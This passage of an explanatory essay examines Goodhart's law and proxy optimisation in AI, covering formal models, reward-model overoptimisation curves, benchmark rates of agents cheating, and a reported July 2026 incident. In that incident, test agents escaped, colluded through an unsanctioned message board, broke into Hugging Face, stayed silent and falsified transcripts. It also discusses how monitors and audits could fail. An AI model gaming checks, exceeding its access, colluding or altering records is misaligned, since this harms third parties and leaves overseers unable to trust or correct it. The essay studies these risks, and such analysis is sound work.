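where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, according to a formula from Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the result is −0.25, so each extra point on the proxy lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. In practice this case is not very worrying. The proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and anyone who checked it on ordinary data would reject it.

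Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes by what finally happens to the goal. The effect is benign if the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. This is a stricter meaning of "strong" than in the 2024 paper. With normal distributions, the effect is benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. They produce the strong effect using a goal that averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and they make huge errors most likely where the goal is lowest. In one version, candidates whose proxy exceeds 20 have an expected goal of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for candidates chosen at random.

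El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case is harder to detect because the proxy can correlate with the goal as closely as we like. The error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal's value is lower. Stronger selection on the proxy therefore favours outcomes with low goal values, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

These proofs show that such harm is possible but don't establish how often it occurs. The human cases suggest, though, that this kind of dependence is realistic. In Chicago, pressure increased cheating mainly in weak classes, and Khrushchev chose Riazan for the meat campaign because of milk figures its officials had falsified.

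A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how dependence can arise without dishonesty. A program recommends content to a user whose stated tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the designer's measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the user's true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 but gave a true satisfaction of only 986, whereas another version would have given 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this toy example as evidence that real recommenders fail so badly.

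### When a proxy leaves something out

Optimising a proxy can also cause a reversal without any random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of goods that a person cares about. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. The person gives an AI system a proxy that counts only some of the goods, and the system keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

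They prove that if this process settles, every good missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing good were still above its minimum, the system could give up a little of it, use the freed resources for a good the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four amounts, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, none of the four amounts can fall below zero, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

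| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy brings real improvements, so the designer has good reason to be pleased. But the designer can't tell from the proxy alone when the best point has passed and further optimisation is making the results worse.

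This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who spent all eight hours on speed and none on care. But a human agent eventually gets tired, and the bonus stops being worth the extra effort. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, effort is no burden to the system, so it stops only when it can't increase the proxy any further.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The main condition, compactness, is roughly that, for any level of value we choose, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Some good missing from the proxy must also be able to fall far enough.

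Neth's 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. Suppose we care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and resources require that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. A system that maximises only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. That total is a fall from 6 if the system started with 3 units of each, but a rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation leaves us worse off than before. It is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can do harm in such a world too.

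Neth proposes two replacements. Under "Minimal Balance", the best achievable state has at least some of an unmeasured good, so completely optimising the proxy misses that state. The stricter "Actual Balance" requires that we now have some of an unmeasured good, and that every achievable state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. Completely optimising the proxy then leaves us worse off than when we started.

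This is an improvement, because people can judge whether Actual Balance holds in a particular case. Most parents would probably say that a school with no science, music or play is worse than their present one, whatever its arithmetic scores. But both conditions concern the end of the process, not how soon it arrives. Neth also points out that a lack of control might prevent the failure, since other causes keep changing the world. This may be partly why schools under test pressure still teach some music. A head teacher has to deal with parents, staff and the law, so can't eliminate everything that isn't measured.

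Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either stopping the system from affecting goods that the proxy leaves out or letting people replace the proxy at regular intervals. The second remedy works if the system doesn't waste resources, each new proxy covers the goods that currently matter most, and the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react. So the damage depends on how quickly people correct the proxy relative to how quickly the system optimises it. China's grain procurement would not have met the condition on speed, because deaths peaked within months.

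Neth objects that choosing the right goods each time requires measuring the things that were hard enough to measure that a proxy was needed. A less demanding policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse. This requires judging only the direction of change, though the harm may appear late or have some other cause.

### Measured curves of proxy against true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure these curves carefully in language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judgement with a large reward model, the "gold model". The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models, with the gold model's score as the goal and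 the smaller models' scores as the proxies.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. Gao and his co-authors measured how far each method moved the chatbot's answers from their original distribution, using a standard quantity called KL divergence, and took its square root, d. The gold score then followed

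d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. α describes the early gains and β how quickly they fade. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers lowers the score, but it would take about 200 billion to undo the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the original chatbot, because each training step starts where the last one ended.

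Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its proxy and gold scores diverged by about the same amount. They tested only two sizes of chatbot, so this is weak evidence that more capable systems don't exploit a proxy more.

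Regressional failure can't explain why the gold score falls, because independent normal errors would make the score rise forever. Gao and his co-authors attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the chatbot produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers become very long.

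Their formula for reinforcement learning also gives a mathematical reason to replace a proxy before it stops being useful. If developers divide the training into k stages and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one, the final gold score should rise by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

The study's main limitation is that the gold model was also a proxy, so an answer that fooled both people and the reward model would have counted as a success. Gao and his co-authors also thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

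The formula has also fitted results in at least one other setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the goal, the reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Discouraging long answers did not prevent the decline.

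Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a firm limit on optimisation. Gao's successful prediction is partly evidence against this, but it depended on a gold score that the researchers could check at any time. Developers of a real product have no such score for what they ultimately want. They could still use people's careful ratings of a sample of answers as an audit measure, and stop optimising when those ratings begin to fall.

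### How often AI agents cheat

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or managing files. The main concern is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. An agent might rewrite a test so that broken code passes it, much as some Chicago teachers changed their pupils' wrong test answers to right ones.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan compared 20 models on 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared, deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest,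 at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

The best result came from one of the most capable models, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. But developers now have a reason to lower this particular number. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which should slow any gaming of the benchmark.

These rates measure something different from the 4 to 5% of Chicago classrooms where Jacob and Levitt found cheating. The Chicago figure is the share of classrooms where cheating occurred on at least one of four tests in a year. An agent may do hundreds of tasks in a day. If it had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each one, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

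The Chicago figure also covers a whole school system, including many teachers with little reason to cheat, while Gray Swan chose scenarios to study cheating. An average rate of 4% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats occasionally in all of them, or that it always cheats in one and never in the others. In the second case, every copy of the model would cheat whenever that situation arose, whereas a school district's teachers differ from one another.

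The methods of detecting cheating differ too. Jacob and Levitt had only answer sheets and missed many cases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used another AI model to read the full record of each run, but it still treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, which did not prompt models to cheat, the cheating rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 7.8 to 14.1%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called it wrong less than half the time. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly warns that its counts of cheating show what its detection tool found and don't measure any model's true rate.

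A model's cheating rate changes a lot with the setting, which is perhaps the best reason not to treat it as a fixed property of the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
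|---|---|
| First round, with an empty record | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| After seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat | 34% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing one agent alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often a team of agents would cheat. Detecting a cheating method may do little good if other agents can still read how it worked.

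InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

None of these rates measures harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, only 6% of which involve reward hacking. An AI classifier rated 41% of the incidents negligible and 3.4% severe, meaning critical or irreversible damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about some failures than others, so these shares are only a rough guide.

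AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A benchmark could count this break-in as one instance of cheating, the same as deleting a file.

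## Whether the human record limits the harm to expect from AI systems

Teachers, bankers and generals have gamed their targets, and most of their institutions survived. Some people see this as a reason not to worry much about AI systems that optimise proxies. Others think that whatever limited the damage when people gamed targets may not apply to AI systems. This has been debated since 2019.

### A forecast and an economist's reply

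Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many messages and keep the ones that work. When helping him decide, the result that matters is what kind of society follows, and nobody can learn about that by quick trial and error. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion much faster than good advice.

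Police forces might use AI systems to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. The systems could do this by preventing crime, but eventually they would do it by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. For a while people would notice such problems, improve the measures and ban the worst tricks. As society became more complicated, they would have to hand this work to AI systems too, which would pursue measurable targets of their own. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

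Christiano's forecast also has a more sudden version. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence for its own purposes would try to score well, because that would lead people to trust it and give it more work. If many such systems ran important parts of the economy, a war or a large cyberattack might cause them to fail together, and people might not recover. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

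*Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, a sceptical post, argues that the gradual version depends on the claim that the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals is much larger for machine learning than for human institutions. Otherwise AI would only add to a problem that people have lived with for centuries.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replies that this is an agency problem, which economists have studied at length. Hanson expects AI agents to earn agency rents, like the teacher who raised scores by drilling, but thinks that these rents and the principal's losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose a company delegates work worth 100 and loses 20 because its agents don't do quite what it wants, so it keeps 80. If better agents double both the value and the loss, it keeps 160.

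Better agents leave the company worse off only if the loss grows faster than the value of their work. If the loss grew with the square of the value, the company would lose 80 on work worth 200 and keep 120. It would do best when the work was worth 250, and at 500 it would keep nothing. Gao and colleagues later measured a curve of this shape when they selected a chatbot's answers with an imperfect reward model, so such losses occur in at least one narrow setting.

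Hanson knows of nothing in the agency literature that finds losses growing like this because agents are smarter. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and their models still produce modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom, and says it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupid advisers. He concludes that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain why AI agents are radically different from the agents economists have studied.

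This is a reasonable demand, because people have delegated work to specialists who knew far more than they did, and have gained enormously from it. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports a similar point from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that since the industrial revolution people seem to have used more proxies and optimised them harder, while life has got better. Science and trade might have improved life despite the proxies, so this is weak evidence about any particular target, but it is still a good reason to doubt that heavier use of proxies normally makes a society worse off. A critic who replies to Hanson that AI is new also needs to say which conditions have changed and whether each change makes failures worse.

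### What the economic models take for granted

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether the forecast required extremely high agency rents, and Christiano said it did not. AI systems could earn ordinary rents while people also became richer, much as China's rise has made Americans richer. The danger Christiano had in mind was AI systems accumulating influence over many years, until people had little say in the future or lost a conflict. Agency models don't cover this, because they estimate what an agent gains from a job and not what the agent does with those gains. An employee who buys a gun with ordinary wages and shoots the employer has not earned an unusually large agency rent.

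Hanson's objection still applies when the delegated work itself does the harm, as it did in the human cases. For failures of this kind, Carlier and Davidson argue that the models' assumptions exclude much of what could go wrong.

One assumption is that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett gave an example where this fails. Someone rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking that the only method is to capture and store it. If a chemical reaction would also reduce it but indirectly kill everyone, the reward is an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists seldom write such models because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumptions. The scarcity of these models is therefore not evidence that such things can't happen.

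A commenter on the post objects that real principals overlook things all the time, so economists would have filled this gap if it left many real agency problems unexplained. The objection has some merit, but in several of the worst human cases the principal kept the target despite being warned. Soviet fisheries officials, for example, kept theirs after reading their own scientists' reports that the whales were running out. A model in which an informed principal sets the bonus to zero doesn't explain this kind of failure either.

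Principal-agent models also rarely have an agent who is more capable than the principal. Carlier and Davidson searched for exceptions, asked several specialists, and found two. A "perfectly rational" agent in the usual model picks the best option from a short list the economist wrote. A more capable AI system would think of options not on the list, and the models don't vary this ability, which is the kind of intelligence people worry about.

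Finally, most of the models assume that someone will enforce the contract. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, responds to Hanson's example with real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost the throne, and probably his life, to the uncle who was supposed to protect him. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at about ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish agents who go too far.

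Commenters pointed out that a list of deposed rulers is a very biased sample. A fairer test would compare how often advisers overthrew child rulers and adult rulers, since a higher rate among children would suggest that a gap in ability makes delegation more dangerous. Nobody in the exchange made that comparison. Armstrong's main point doesn't depend on it, though, and the Colombian evidence supports his point, since murders of civilians rose more where the courts were weaker.

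Carlier and Davidson think that people would promptly notice if they could not enforce their agreements with AI systems, and would stop using them. This argument depends heavily on people noticing promptly, but the median correction lag in the human cases was five and a half years, and Wells Fargo kept its quotas for about 14 years after the first clear sign of trouble. One commenter said that people might also keep using the systems because the benefits outweighed the losses they could see.

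### What a past failure can prove

China's grain targets contributed to a famine, which proves that targets can contribute to deaths on that scale, however many other targets were harmless. Treating the worst past case as the limit on future harm assumes that future conditions will be no worse than past ones.

Even this premise doesn't quite give an upper limit. Suppose the eleven failures with known correction lags and the next failure are all random draws from the same process. Each of the twelve is equally likely to be the worst, so the next one has a 1 in 12 chance of setting a new record. After 100 failures the chance would be 1 in 101. The new record might be only slightly worse than the old one or, if the distribution has a heavy tail, far worse.

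Even if the harm from AI systems could not exceed that of the Chinese famine, this would be little reassurance. People who find the human record reassuring are usually thinking of typical failures, such as a sales scheme that wastes 7% of revenue or a state test that exaggerates pupils' progress. These cases are good evidence of what happens when institutions that work reasonably well are under moderate pressure to meet targets. They are evidence about AI only to the extent that the same conditions hold.

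Both sides therefore bear a burden of proof. Hanson can fairly ask why AI would be worse than human agents, but anyone who says it will be no worse is also making a claim about conditions nobody has observed yet. There is more evidence now than in 2019, and it is mixed.

### Faster search, and motives that may not match

People take time to learn how to game a measure, as the teachers in the Kenyan trial did, but AI agents can learn much faster. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. When one of them later found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds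 of others were using it within hours.

This difference in speed makes failures worse, though developers can use the same speed to look for loopholes before they rely on a measure. A developer can do something close to hiring a thousand teachers for a weekend to find every way of cheating on the June test, which no town could do. The search helps only if the loopholes it finds are the ones that matter later.

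The motives of people and AI systems are harder to compare. Most human agents share some of their principal's aims. Teachers generally want children to learn, and many people dislike lying even when it pays. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how often people and AI models obeyed dishonest instructions. In one experiment, participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls, and higher reports earned more money. In another, the agent declared income for tax. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, people acting as agents obeyed only about 25 to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 60% of such instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

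The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones, and the stakes were tiny. Warnings reduced the cheating. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting and appeared at the end of the user's own instructions, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. An explicit ban works only for tricks that somebody has thought of, so it would not have helped the town where nobody had heard of drilling.

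The experiments also showed that people were less honest when they delegated to a machine. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15% chose full honesty when they could set a machine's dial anywhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. Köbis and colleagues think that a vague goal lets people profit from cheating without having to ask for it. An executive who sets a sales quota is in a similar position, because they can benefit from forged accounts without telling anyone to forge them.

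In principle, AI developers have an advantage because they can train a system's motives far more directly than an employer can change a person's. In Gray Swan's tests, the best model cheated in under 1% of runs. But motives that look good in one setting may still fail in another. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), many of the July agents recognised that attacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most of them continued. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue", an argument that Wells Fargo's branch staff might also have recognised. Another agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks, but kept using the access it had gained.

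### Accomplices, copies and shared faults

Large frauds by people need accomplices, as the fake meat receipts in Riazan did, and each additional accomplice might refuse or inform.

The July incident suggests that AI agents may not provide this check. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered telling OpenAI, and none that told it. If 1,200 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a crime, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about 1 in 170,000.

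Most of the agents were copies of one internal model, so their choices were not independent. Greenblatt estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Whatever makes one copy stay silent is likely to affect the rest, so a conspiracy of a thousand copies may have only a few chances to leak, compared with about a thousand for a conspiracy of a thousand people.

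The economic literature that Hanson draws on answers part of his challenge. He lists several things it has found to make agency problems worse, including agents who can coordinate easily and actions that principals can't see. If copies of a model coordinate more easily than human strangers do, existing theory predicts bigger losses, whether or not the agents are smarter.

The same theory also gives a reason for optimism. Agents are harder to manage when each one is unique, but copies are easy to replace. Carlier and Davidson therefore suggest that competition among AI agents could keep agency rents low, because a principal could choose the agent that posed the smallest incentive problem. This works only if the agents compete, and in July some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

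Copying also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose 1,000 organisations use AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, we should expect about 10, and there will almost never be more than 25. If all the organisations use the same model and it has one hidden fault with a 1% chance of appearing, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. In this example, the average failure rate among people would be a fair guide to the average number of AI failures, but it would greatly understate the number in the worst year.

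The human record contains a milder version of this problem. Credit rating models understated how likely mortgages across the country were to default together. The grain targets and the Colombian rewards also applied nationwide, so there was no large unaffected area to limit the damage. Christiano worries about a similar failure in an economy that runs on AI, where a shock causes some automated systems to fail and their failures push others into situations they weren't trained for.

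The worst human failures, in China and Colombia, relied on the power to coerce or kill people, which a chatbot that inflates its scores does not have for now. Whether AI systems gain that power depends on what people decide to hand over, and Christiano's forecast includes automated police forces and armies.

### What principals can do to an AI system but not to a person

The best reason to expect less harm from AI systems is that the people who deploy them can run the same system thousands of times before trusting it, which no employer can do with an employee. If the system cheats in 1% of runs, 300 runs give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Testing works less well for rare behaviour. If the system cheats once in 100,000 runs, the same chance of catching it takes about 300,000 runs, and a popular system may do that many tasks in a few hours.

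Principals can also keep detailed records of what AI agents do. The investigators in the July case had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and they published their findings about six weeks after the period they studied. The public did not learn what the Soviet fleets had done until 21 years after large-scale illegal whaling ended. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

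Records help only once someone reads them. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack. Agents may also try to alter the records. In July, the agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, though every instance found was an obvious test of the method.

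Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* why full records don't make an AI agent fully visible. A supervising system doesn't see everything its agents have read. It can't tell what a model will do from the model's billions of numerical settings, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its decision. Rauba and colleagues recommend borrowing remedies from economics, such as better monitoring to deal with hidden actions and better screening to detect agents that only appear to share the principal's goals.

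Screening can favour AI systems that only seem honest, just as employers can hire people who only seem honest. Christiano argues that if people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Retraining has the same problem. It can correct a fault in every copy of a system at once, which no school district can do with its teachers, but it can also teach the system to misbehave only where nobody is looking.

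People can sometimes stop a system quickly once they have decided to. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how in 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. None of the human failures ended that quickly after exposure. But the shutdown also affected customers who were using the models well. As more hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on such systems, switching them off will cause more disruption, and officials will have more reason to hesitate.

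The same AI systems could also work as auditors. Human auditors are expensive, so the Chinese factory managers inspected at most 5% of their goods, while an AI auditor could read everything. Investigators of the July incident relied heavily on AI to search the large volume of evidence. Axios reports that the AI sometimes missed things or was confidently wrong.

An auditor also needs different blind spots from the system it checks. Two auditors that each miss 20% of failures independently will together miss 4%, but if they are copies of the same model and miss the same failures, the second adds nothing. Christiano argues that automated auditors would be subject to the same pressure towards seeking influence as other AI systems. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, but the possibility is a good reason to have humans do some of the auditing.

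### How far harm grows before someone stops it

These differences change both how quickly harm grows and how long it lasts. If the harm doubles every D years, and it takes L years to stop, then by the end it will have multiplied by

2^(L/D).

| Time for the harm to double | Growth after 1 month | Growth after 1 year | Growth after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.01 times | 1.07 times | 1.4 times |
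| 2 years | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.12 times | 4 times | about 1,000 times |

The median time to correction in the human cases was about five years. Harm that doubles every ten years becomes 1.4 times as large during a delay of that length, while harm that doubles every six months becomes about 1,000 times as large. To limit the faster growth to 1.4 times, an institution would have to react within three months.

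The difference in total harm is smaller but still large. If the failure starts by causing one unit of harm a year, then over five years it causes about 6 units in the slow case and about 740 in the fast one.

Neither doubling time is a forecast, because nobody has measured how quickly the harm from AI systems that optimise proxies is growing, and no harm can double forever. People also tend to notice a bigger problem sooner. Suppose they notice the harm when it reaches 100 units a year and then take 18 months to stop it, about as long as the quicker human institutions took after exposure. The harm peaks at about 111 units a year if it doubles every ten years, and at 800 if it doubles every six months. For a failure that everyone can see, the delay after exposure therefore matters most. If a failure hides its own growth, as Volkswagen's software did, the delay before exposure matters too.

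If AI capabilities grow gradually, people will probably get several chances to notice and fix failures, and the human record will be a reasonable guide to how well they do it. This could still go badly in two ways. Christiano describes one, in which the work of correction gradually passes to systems with the same faults. In the other, people notice the problem but can no longer undo it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compares widespread delegation to AI with taking on 100 billion employees. By then, AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world. Their goals would conflict with reversing the change, and together they would be powerful enough to prevent it.

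Christiano also points out that people may not pay for expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning, and that if they always stop small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them. The July incident could be such a warning. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards.

If capabilities grow suddenly, correction after the fact may not help. Even the fastest institutions in the human record would have no time to react to a system that went from harmless to dangerous in a month, so safety would depend on precautions already in place. That record is of very little use here, because no group of people has ever become vastly more capable within a month. The nearest comparison may be the Chinese famine, where deaths peaked within months of the 1959 grain procurement. The officials' abilities had not grown,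 but the harm arrived faster than the government was willing to respond.

### Whether institutions will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of change in society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues at greater length that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention.

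If they are right, harm that depends on adoption should grow at a rate nearer the top of the table than the bottom. A hospital has to buy an AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before the system can do much damage, which leaves time for problems to appear elsewhere. But institutions are also slow to correct problems. American states are still reporting inflated test scores more than two decades after researchers exposed the problem. If institutions take twice as long to adopt AI and twice as long to correct its problems, L/D stays the same, and so does the growth in harm before anyone stops it.

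Kapoor and colleagues don't treat slow institutions as a guarantee of safety. They say institutions need serious reform, and that resilience, society's ability to withstand failures, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their first tests of this.

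On one point they are closer to Christiano than their general outlook suggests. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones, much like the gap on which Christiano's forecast depends. This suggests that AI will put more pressure on measurable goals than on the harder-to-measure goals behind them. It doesn't establish that the forecast is right, since people may respond by keeping open-ended work for themselves.

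Their argument about pace also applies better to some harms than to others. Slow adoption limits what AI can do inside hospitals, banks and schools. It did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were taking a test inside the company that built them. Christiano expects that if progress is very fast, the same basic problems will arise inside an AI laboratory before the technology has spread across the world. The laboratory's own institutions would then set the pace.
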